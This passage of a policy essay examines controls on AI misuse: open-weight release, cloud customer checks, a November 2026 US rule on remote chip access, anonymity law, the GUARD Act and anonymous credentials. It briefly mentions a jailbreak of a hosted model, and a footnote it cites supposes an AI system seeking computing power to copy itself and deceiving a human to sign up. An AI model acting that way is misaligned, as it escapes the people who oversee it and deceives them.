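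The six-month delay is most useful against software flaws, where it gives defenders the same kind of head start as vetted access does. It is less useful against fake pictures or scam messages, which no repair will stop, and it is too short to prepare a country for a new disease.

Some attackers will also stay with hosted models for convenience or quality. The criminals and spies whom Anthropic caught in 2026 used Claude, although they could have downloaded other models. Account checks therefore still affect many people who could in principle avoid them.

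### Where control is still possible

Authorities have four other places to intervene.

| Point of control | What an authority can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model | Existing copies, and models published in other countries |
| Cloud computing | Make companies that rent out chips check their customers | People who own a suitable computer |
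| Chips | Restrict who can buy advanced chips | Chips already sold, and smuggled ones |
| Services needed to cause harm | Make suppliers check orders and customers | Harm that needs no supplier |

DNA synthesis is the main example of a service needed to cause harm. Someone who wanted to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon might need custom DNA from a specialised company. Many of these companies compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the advice came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. A determined buyer may still find a company that does not screen orders, or make the DNA themselves with a laboratory machine.

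Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. The attacker in the clinic example needed only a computer and an internet connection.

### Whether to restrict open release

The main reason to restrict the release of weights is that a developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with a new classifier, and it could ban customers who had used the jailbreak. If it had published the weights, it could have done neither. It would also have learned less about misuse, because it would not have seen any requests.

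Open release has large benefits, however. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to a provider. Independent researchers who can't get into schemes such as Daybreak Red can study and modify the model. Businesses in India or Europe can keep using the model even if the American government orders a provider to cut off foreigners, as it did in June.

A national ban on publishing weights may also achieve little. If American developers stop publishing weights and a Chinese company releases an equally capable model a month later, Americans have given up the benefits of open weights for a month's delay. A ban achieves more when a country's own developers are far ahead of other developers who publish weights.

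These considerations favour a narrow restriction. Developers should remain free to publish most models, because the models are useful and people could do similar harm with ones that are already public. If tests show that a model gives amateurs substantial new help with killing large numbers of people, its developer should hold back the weights at least until defences improve. This restriction works only if someone runs good tests before release, and a government can enforce it only on developers within its reach.

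In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but did not apply to published weights. The government never enforced the framework, and in November 2026 the bureau removed the control on weights along with most of the framework's other provisions.

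### Early proposals to check cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how bank-style customer checks could work for computing power, an idea Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested. A cloud company would verify the identity of any customer who used more than a set amount of computing power, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who matched high-risk profiles drawn up by the government. The government could make the company refuse service to some of them.

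Egan and Heim wanted to base the threshold on the total number of operations, or calculations, a customer had run. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour, and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at what the customer is computing. Egan and Heim conclude that the scheme requires no trade-off with privacy. This is broadly right about the customer's work, but a customer who has to prove their identity still loses some privacy.

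They also argue that renting is easier to control than selling, because an exporter cannot take back a chip or limit how the buyer uses it, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They therefore oppose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, who might build up their own industry or rent elsewhere if banned.

In a footnote, they raise the possibility that the customer is an AI system trying to get more computing power, for instance to copy itself. Checking that every large customer is a real legal entity would make this harder, although such a system could hire a human to sign up or deceive one into doing so.

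Egan and Heim's proposed scheme covered the development of advanced models. It did not cover the computing needed to run finished models, which they left for later work, so it would not have identified most users of open-weight models.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, including small ones. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. American customers would have been exempt, but cloud companies would first have had to establish which customers were American. The proposal remained a draft.

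### The rule of November 2026

The current American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, targets companies from China and other restricted countries that rent American chips in third countries. Overseas data centres that serve these companies must now identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the department's earlier opinions on remote use had also put rented computing power outside export controls. The new rule narrows that exception by attaching conditions to the chips. Sending a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, is an export, and the exporter may now need a licence because of who will use the chip remotely.

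The text of the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in "Group D:5". These are countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Four activities can require a licence:

- **Supplying chips to a data centre.** A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give a covered company access to a significant amount of computing.
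- **Taking on a covered customer later.** If the chips are already installed, the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence.
- **Continuing an existing service.** A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- **Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.** The department considers these countries unusually likely to be used for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says are monthly.

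The department will decide on applications for data centres case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, from the licence requirement.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether a person or company in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Singaporean company therefore has to find out who owns that company. It does not have to identify the engineer who logs in, because the licence requirement depends on where the company and its parent have their headquarters.

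Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one unit. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

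989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and it takes about 760 of them to reach the limit. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would do the same.

The new limit is less than half of what the department's January 2025 framework allowed under an exception for small amounts of computing power. That exception let a single recipient receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

### A training run and a single server

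California's law and the FRONTIER bill apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. The training then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

Dividing by 3,600 seconds per hour gives about 69 million chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a company would need nearly 8,000 chips running for a whole year.

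Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. Many open-weight models fit on one server with eight such chips, and smaller ones run on a good home computer.

| Activity | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10²⁶ operations | 7,900 | One year | 69 million | 100% |
| Renting as many chips as the November limit allows | 760 | One year | 6.7 million | 10% |
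| Running a model on one server | 8 | One year | 70,000 | 0.1% |
| Running it for one evening | 8 | 6 hours | 48 | 0.00007% |

A company that stayed at the November limit would need more than ten years to complete the training run. The rule is therefore strict enough to affect companies well below the frontier. But the clinic's attacker, running an open-weight model on a rented server for an evening, would have used about 1% of the chips the limit allows. Even if the attacker had worked for a Chinese company, the data centre would not have needed a licence.

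A government could lower the threshold for identity checks to a single server. Cloud companies would then have to check large numbers of universities, small firms and hobbyists, and the checks would still miss anyone using their own server. Most cloud companies already have their customers' billing details, so a court order may be enough to identify who rented a server. Formal identity checks would help most where people pay with vouchers or cryptocurrency.

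Checks on large customers could still expose some misuse, because someone who wants to run many thousands of agents at once may need dozens of servers. At eight chips per server, 760 chips would fill 95 servers.

The November rule measures how fast the rented chips can work, whereas Egan and Heim would have counted the work done. The department's measure is easier to apply in advance, since a data centre knows how many chips it is about to rent out. But it treats a company that rents 1,000 chips for a week the same as one that rents them for a year, although the second could do 52 times as much computing.

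### Shell companies and foreign data centres

A company that expects to be refused computing power can rent it through another company. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how Chinese companies such as Huawei could obtain controlled chips through third parties or rent overseas data centres that held them legitimately.

American officials suspect a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to Tang, it also supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in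 relations with China. The authorities had known the company's name for at least two years, so identifying it was not the main obstacle.

Selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already required a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* dates the requirement to November 2023, but the department had to restate it in May 2026 after a year of uncertainty about which rules it was enforcing. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites a single anonymous industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime. The May guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

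Checking ownership is difficult when the owner wants to hide. Suppose a lawyer in Dubai holds all the shares of a new company on behalf of a firm in Shenzhen. The public register, if there is one, lists only the lawyer. A data centre might become suspicious because a company with two employees wants 2,000 chips. American export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so the data centre can't protect itself by asking no questions. If it asks and receives convincing forgeries, it may rent out the chips in good faith.

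In September 2025 the department issued a separate ownership rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the rule two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.

A customer might also stay under the limit at each site by splitting its rental among data centres that are not linked. The limit covers linked data centres together, so a company that rented 700 chips at each of twelve sites and connected them for one training run would exceed it. Keeping the sites separate would be a poor way to train a large model, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished one, since the copies do not need to communicate.

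The rule still applies to computing power rented from a foreign company if the company's chips are American. Morrison Foerster point out that it applies even when a foreign-made machine contains only a small number of controlled chips. The rule does not cover a data centre full of Chinese-designed chips, unless those chips are subject to American export law for some other reason.

Chinese companies may also be able to buy American chips directly. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and some of the chips may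 be slower than an H100. Even so, Tencent's approval covers about nineteen times as many chips as the training example.

These sales are hard to reconcile with a limit of 760 rented chips. Egan and Heim argued that the United States could cut off a Chinese customer of a Malaysian data centre but could not take back a chip in Shenzhen. The department tried to keep some control by attaching conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the company that receives the chips to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. The department therefore depends on Chinese companies to enforce American restrictions on their own customers.

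### Prospects for an international agreement

Customer checks work better when more countries require them, because a customer refused in one country can otherwise go to another. The November rule tries to pressure other countries into requiring them. The department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chip sales. Malaysia and Singapore have both investigated possible diversion of chips, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would not let itself be used to get around export controls.

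Such pressure will not persuade China. The day after the department released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The Chinese government has little reason to help enforce a rule that restricts companies for being Chinese.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global system of controls on advanced chips, meant to make a halt to the development of the most powerful models enforceable. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt. A global registry would track chips from the factory onwards, sellers would check buyers, and the chips' locations would be verified after the sale. Built-in limits could stop chips from contributing to very large training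 runs. They model the system on inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons, and acknowledge that some of the hardware does not exist yet and that governments may not be willing to take part.

Inspections could plausibly work for large training runs. Eight thousand chips need a large building and around ten megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide from inspectors with access to company records. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for open-weight models, because inspectors can guard a stock of uranium but can't count the copies of a file or search every building that might contain a server.

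A treaty might therefore delay the next dangerous model without identifying the users of existing ones. Even that agreement would probably require the United States to accept the same inspections of its own data centres that it wanted in China.

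## Privacy, free speech and the case for anonymous use

People who want to avoid account checks can run an open-weight model, so the checks mostly identify ordinary users of hosted models. Many of them ask about things they would not discuss under their own names. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

Suppose a nurse suspects that her hospital is billing insurers for scans nobody performed. Before telling anyone, she wants to know whether this is fraud, which records would prove it and whether the law protects nurses who report it. A chatbot can explain all of this. If she believes the chatbot's provider keeps her passport details with the conversation, she may not ask, and the false billing may continue. Someone planning to leave a violent partner has a similar reason to hesitate, as does an immigrant unsure of his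 legal status or a party official who has begun to doubt the party.

Fear of being identified can cause this harm even if no hacker or official ever looks at the records. The harm is also harder to see than misuse of AI, which produces victims and police files, because nobody reports a question they decided not to ask. A legislature that counts only recorded harm will therefore tend to require too much identification.

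The nurse may be less anonymous than she thinks, since a paid subscription already gives the provider a billing name. An identity check makes the biggest difference to people with a free account and a throwaway email address, a group that includes some of the most frightened and some of the most dangerous users.

### Inquiring, speaking and being on file

Defenders of anonymity make three separate claims.

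- **People have a right to inquire unobserved.** This protects the nurse's questions. A provider that logs them intrudes on her privacy even if the log shows only an account number, because the questions may reveal who she is.
- **People have a right to speak without a name.** This protects the unsigned letter she later sends to a newspaper. A watermark that led readers to her account would threaten it, but a private check at sign-up might not.
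- **Storing identities beside conversations is dangerous.** Thieves, opponents in a lawsuit or a future government may get hold of the file. The danger depends on how long the provider keeps names and text, and whether it keeps them together.

### Two Supreme Court cases

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 under a law that required campaign literature to show its author's name and address.

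The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It applied "exacting scrutiny", which required Ohio to show that the law was narrowly tailored to an overriding public interest. Ohio argued that requiring names helped inform voters and helped the state catch liars. The Court answered that voters learn little from the name of a private citizen they don't know, and that Ohio already punished false campaign statements directly. The law also covered leaflets that were true.

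*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires a website to verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. A federal judge blocked the law partly because Texas had "more effective and less restrictive" options, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. An appeals court then upheld the age check, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) agreed by six votes to three.

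Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state's power to keep material that is obscene for minors away from them "necessarily includes the power to require proof of age" (Communications Daily, *SCOTUS Rules 6-3 to Uphold Texas Age-Verification Law for Porn-Site Access*, 2025). He reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid the age check, so any burden on them is incidental.

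The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the law must advance important interests unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden "substantially more speech than necessary", according to Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court sets new standards for restricting online adult sexual content*. Strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy because it requires a law narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, according to ABA Journal. Howe (2025), in *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites*, reports that Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny because the law impedes adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

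*Paxton* did not overrule *McIntyre*. The Ohio law in *McIntyre* required an author's name on political leaflets, while the Texas law in *Paxton* requires proof that readers are adults and forbids websites to keep the identifying information afterwards. A government that cited *Paxton* to justify a permanent list of chatbot users' names would be applying it far beyond what the Court decided.

The decision also depends on the kind of material. Most of what people ask chatbots is not obscene, even by the standard for minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down.

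None of these cases limits what a private company may ask of its customers. The First Amendment restrains governments, so OpenAI and Anthropic can require customers to show a passport without raising a constitutional question, unless the government forces them to.

### Whether using a chatbot is speech, reading or conduct

American courts have not settled how to classify chatbot use legally. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida heard a suit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The judge was not ready to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

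The answer probably depends on what the user is doing.

| Activity | Closest category | Consequence for an identity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about a symptom or a law | Reading | A court should be suspicious of a rule that makes people identify themselves first |
| Publishing a leaflet drafted with a model | Speech | *McIntyre* protects the unsigned leaflet |
| Sending an agent into someone's computer system | Conduct | The government can regulate it much as it regulates driving |

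In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a kind of registration for readers. The post office was holding back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it, and the Court ruled against this because people would be afraid to send in the card. A chatbot user who has to upload a passport before asking about an extremist party is in a similar position.

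An agent may do all three activities in one session, reading about software flaws, writing a report and then testing a server. A rule that applies only once the agent acts on someone else's system would be easier to defend than one that applies to everyone who opens an account, and it would still cover the agent that attacked the clinic.

### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European law protects personal data as well as speech, and the GDPR, its main data-protection law, also binds companies. It lets a provider collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and it gives extra protection to health data, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone. Anthropic's face checks therefore raise a legal question under the GDPR that they do not raise under the US Constitution.

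Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a European government can require identification only if the measure has a basis in law, respects the core of the right it limits and pursues a legitimate aim. The measure must also be necessary, which rules it out if a less intrusive one would work as well. Even the least intrusive effective measure must be proportionate, so it fails if the loss of privacy outweighs the benefit.

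Two court decisions show how much the legality of mandatory record-keeping depends on what is stored with a person's name. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made phone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records left out the content of those communications but still revealed people's habits and contacts. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, accepted a German law that made phone companies record the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who bought prepaid SIM cards, but not their calls.

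By analogy, a European law that made AI providers keep a list of verified customers might be upheld, particularly if it covered only risky services, but one that made them store each user's name with their conversations would probably be struck down. An age check that kept a copy of the user's passport would also be hard to justify, since the provider only needs to know that the user is over 18.

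The American test in *Paxton* is easier for a government to pass. Texas did not have to show that its law was the least restrictive option, and the Court did not separately weigh the law's harm to privacy.

### The GUARD Act

A bill before the US Senate, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, would require age checks for some chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with members of both parties in October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee then rewrote it. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both versions.

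| | Original version | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What counts as a companion | A chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and meets one of two further conditions |
| Accepted proof of age | Government ID, or another reliable commercial method | ID, bank or card records, a verified device or app-store account, or another commercially reasonable method |
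| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both versions define a chatbot broadly, as a service that takes open-ended input and gives responses its maker has not fully predetermined. They exclude bots that can discuss only a narrow subject. The committee version applies the age check to a much smaller group, but IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026) still reported after the committee vote that anyone who wanted to use an AI chatbot would have to prove their age.

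Under the committee version, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. They could reopen an account only after verifying that its owner was an adult, and would have to repeat the check periodically. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Minors could not use companions even with a parent's permission.

The bill's definition of a companion is still unclear in borderline cases. One of the two further conditions is that the chatbot "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant that responds warmly to someone describing abuse might qualify. If so, the bill would require age checks for some of the people with the most reason to stay anonymous.

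The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries that the definition could also cover a customer-service bot that sympathises with an angry customer. That seems less likely, because most such bots discuss only the company's products and would fall under the exclusion.

The bill's penalties may lead companies to check every user's age on general chatbots as well as companions. The bill would make it a crime to offer any chatbot while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it describes sexual acts erotically to minors or induces them to harm themselves. The fine is up to $250,000 per offence. The civil penalties also encourage strict checks. A company that wrongly admitted 100 minors to a companion could owe $25 million if each counts as a violation, but it would lose only the business of any adults it wrongly refused, and the bill gives those adults no right of appeal.

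Supporters of age checks point to children who died. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports the case of Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Parents of other children who died or harmed themselves attended the committee vote on the GUARD Act, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). In the same document, Hawley said that no profit justified what companies were doing to families. These cases cannot show how often companion chatbots harm children or how many deaths an age check would prevent, but they do show why supporters consider a box marked "I am over 18" inadequate.

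Critics object to both the check and the ban. EFF argued that under the original version, a company could link every conversation to a verified identity, and that only big companies could afford the checks. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the stored documents would become "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals", as Roll Call reported. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective measures borrowed from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

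EFF says the accepted proofs in the committee version are still tied to a person's real identity. Most are, but the clause allowing any commercially reasonable method could also permit software that estimates age from a face, or a cryptographic proof of age that reveals no name. The bill requires companies to collect as little data as possible and not to share it. However, it sets no fixed date for deletion, and companies could argue that they need to keep the data because they must repeat the check.

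The drafters seem to expect a constitutional challenge. The bill declares that protecting children from companions is a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in strict scrutiny, and the committee added a clause to save the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. The reasoning in *Paxton* would support the age check only if Congress may keep minors away from companions. Congress probably may do so when the conversation is sexual. A ban on simulated friendship is closer to the video game law in *Brown*, unless a court treats the simulation as a product feature rather than speech.

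The committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate on May 11. Hawley demanded an immediate vote, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, but the bill has not become law. Congress has since turned to competing proposals. In August another Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, some about chatbots, that conflict with a package the House had passed, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

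By November, senators hoped to pass a different Hawley bill, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, as part of the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The GUARD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. States may act anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

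### Evidence of harm to honest users

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures and found that it fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches also fell for terms that people rated as personally sensitive.

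PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed about 520 American writers later in 2013. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Those who answered may have been unusually worried about surveillance, so the traffic figures are better evidence.

All three studies concern fear of a government, and an identity check by a company may frighten people less. Pornography sites provide closer evidence. When Louisiana began to require age checks in 2023, Pornhub complied, and its owner reported that traffic from the state fell by about 80%. Many of those visitors probably went to sites that ignored the law, and people may be more embarrassed about pornography than about asking an AI about tax. Even so, a drop of that size suggests that many adults will avoid an identity check if they can.

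Thieves have already obtained documents that people submitted for such checks.

| Company | Why it had the documents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Discord, a chat service (2025) | Users had appealed against decisions about their age | Hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a customer-service contractor |
| Tea, a dating-safety app for women (2025) | Users had to show that they were women | Outsiders copied about 13,000 selfies and ID photos |
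| AU10TIX, an identity-checking firm (2024) | It verified users for other companies | A login that gave access to people's documents was exposed for more than a year, with no confirmed theft |

Tea also exposed more than a million private messages, some about abortions and unfaithful partners, which shows the danger of keeping identities near conversations. At Discord, the documents came from appeals, which suggests that a company can delete images promptly after ordinary checks and still accumulate them from disputed ones. These three incidents don't establish how often such leaks happen, because nobody knows how many firms hold such documents safely.

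Some people have no document to show. EFF says "millions" of Americans lack current government ID. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million adult citizens had no current driving licence, but that only about 2.6 million had no government photo ID at all. About 5.6 million households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The GUARD Act accepts several kinds of proof, so it would completely exclude fewer people than any of these totals might suggest. EFF also mentions people whose ID shows an old address, but a licence with an old address can still prove age.

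Identity checks exclude more people when a service is global. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. A provider that required a passport or identity card everywhere would exclude many of the people who have the least access to a doctor or lawyer.

### Banks, pharmacies and number plates

Defenders of identity checks reply that other services identify people without abolishing privacy. A bank knows its customers' names and much of what they buy. The comparison works well for resellers and companies that send a provider thousands of automated requests, because these are commercial customers with a large capacity to do harm. It works less well for the nurse. Her bank sees that she paid a lawyer, unless she paid in cash, but a chatbot's log shows what she was thinking before she decided to see one.

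Pharmacies offer a more useful model. American pharmacies must check the ID of anyone who buys pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be made into methamphetamine, and record the sale, but they answer questions about it without asking for ID. An AI provider could similarly check ID only for high-risk requests. This is harder with a chatbot because its answer can be the dangerous product, and people with innocent reasons may ask the same questions as people who mean harm. A woman who asks how stalkers hide tracking devices in cars may be looking for one in hers. The provider should give her general advice without an ID check and require one only for help that an attacker could use directly.

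Vehicle registration is the closest comparison for AI agents, since a stranger can report a number plate without learning the owner's name. But the registry needs strict rules on access. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994. The comparison also doesn't extend to people who use AI only to look up information, since drivers have to register a car that can injure others but nobody has to register to read a map.

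Victims also have a right to privacy. The attack on the clinic exposed every patient on its list. *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) concerned a sexual advertisement that someone had placed on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet company reveal who had done it, and the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. The decision requires a way to obtain a name that a company already has, but it does not require companies to collect everyone's name in advance.

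American courts often require a plaintiff to produce evidence of a wrong before they order a company to unmask an anonymous speaker. Under an influential version of this test, set out by a New Jersey court in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), the plaintiff must also try to notify the speaker, and the court must weigh the two sides' interests. If courts applied the same test to AI accounts, the clinic could probably meet it with its server log, but the nurse's employer would fail because it has no evidence of a wrong and only wants to know who had been asking about its bills.

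## Credentials that hide a name until a legal order reveals it

A court can identify the clinic's attacker only if somebody has a record of the attacker's name. But if companies keep every customer's name for this purpose, they will also have the nurse's. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have challenged the assumption that a user must be either anonymous or accountable. Their methods let a company check, ban or help to trace a customer it cannot name.

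In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), Chaum argued that a new electronic payment system should ideally address both personal privacy and the criminal use of payments. In *Security Without Identification*, he later predicted that people would carry a personal "card computer" to handle all their transactions, which phones could now do.

### Blind signatures

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a message without seeing it. In a paper version, a voter puts a ballot in an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official checks the voter's name and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the ballot. The official can later recognise the signature but can't tell whose envelope the ballot came from.

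For an AI service, the issuer could be a company that checks whether people are adults, and the message could be a random serial number. The user shows the signed number to the AI provider, which learns only that the issuer approved somebody.

Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers *n* = 33 and *e* = 3 and keeps *d* = 7 secret. Raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, gives back the original number.

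1. The user picks the serial number 5 and a random factor, 2. Multiplying 5 by 2³ gives 40, which leaves 7. The user sends 7.
2. The issuer checks that the user is an adult and computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28. It returns 28.
3. The user divides by the factor 2 and gets 14, the signature on 5.
4. The provider cubes 14 and gets 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the serial number, so the signature is genuine.

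The user can remove the factor because they cubed it before sending it. The issuer's secret power turns 2³ back into 2, so the issuer returns twice the signature on 5.

The issuer remembers receiving 7 and returning 28. If it later sees the serial number 5 with the signature 14, it can't connect them to that request, because 7 could have hidden a different number. A user with the serial number 13 and the blinding factor 4 would also have sent 7, since 13 × 4³ = 832, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. That user would have divided 28 by 4 to get a signature of 7, whose cube leaves a remainder of 13. The request fits all 20 of the numbers below 33 that share no factor with 33, each with exactly one blinding factor. The user picks the blinding factor at random, so the issuer can't tell from the request which of the 20 numbers it hides.

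More computing power would not help the issuer work out who had obtained which signature either. Somebody who broke the secret key could forge new signatures but still could not trace the old ones.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, because anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the secret number. *RFC 9474*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, specifies a practical version that scrambles the message before signing. This prevents a forgery possible in the toy version, where a cheat can pick 14, cube it and claim to hold a signature on 5. Users also need to confirm that the issuer gives everyone the same public key, because an issuer that used a special key for one suspect could recognise that suspect's signature later.

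A user can copy a signed number, so the provider must keep a list of the numbers it has already accepted. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) describes a scheme for shops that cannot check such a list at the time of sale. Anyone who spends the same coin twice reveals their identity. Crapis and Buterin apply the same idea to AI requests with a deposit scheme in which using one ticket twice reveals the user's secret key.

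Blind signatures work well for one-off checks, such as proof of age. They are less useful against someone who repeatedly misuses a service, because that person can return with a new signed number and look like a new customer.

### Banning a user without knowing their name

To enforce a ban, a provider has to recognise banned people when they come back. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Each issuer gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link those pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

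In one possible design, the issuer checks a passport, then lets the person add one public key to a list of valid keys. The matching secret key stays on the person's phone. To open an account, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that the user has a secret key matching some entry on the list, without showing which entry. The phone also computes a code for that provider:

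*code* = H(*secret key*, *provider's name*)

H is a hash function, like those that protect logs against tampering. The same person always gets the same code at one provider and an unrelated code at another. To ban a user, a provider adds their code to a blocklist and refuses any new account with that code.

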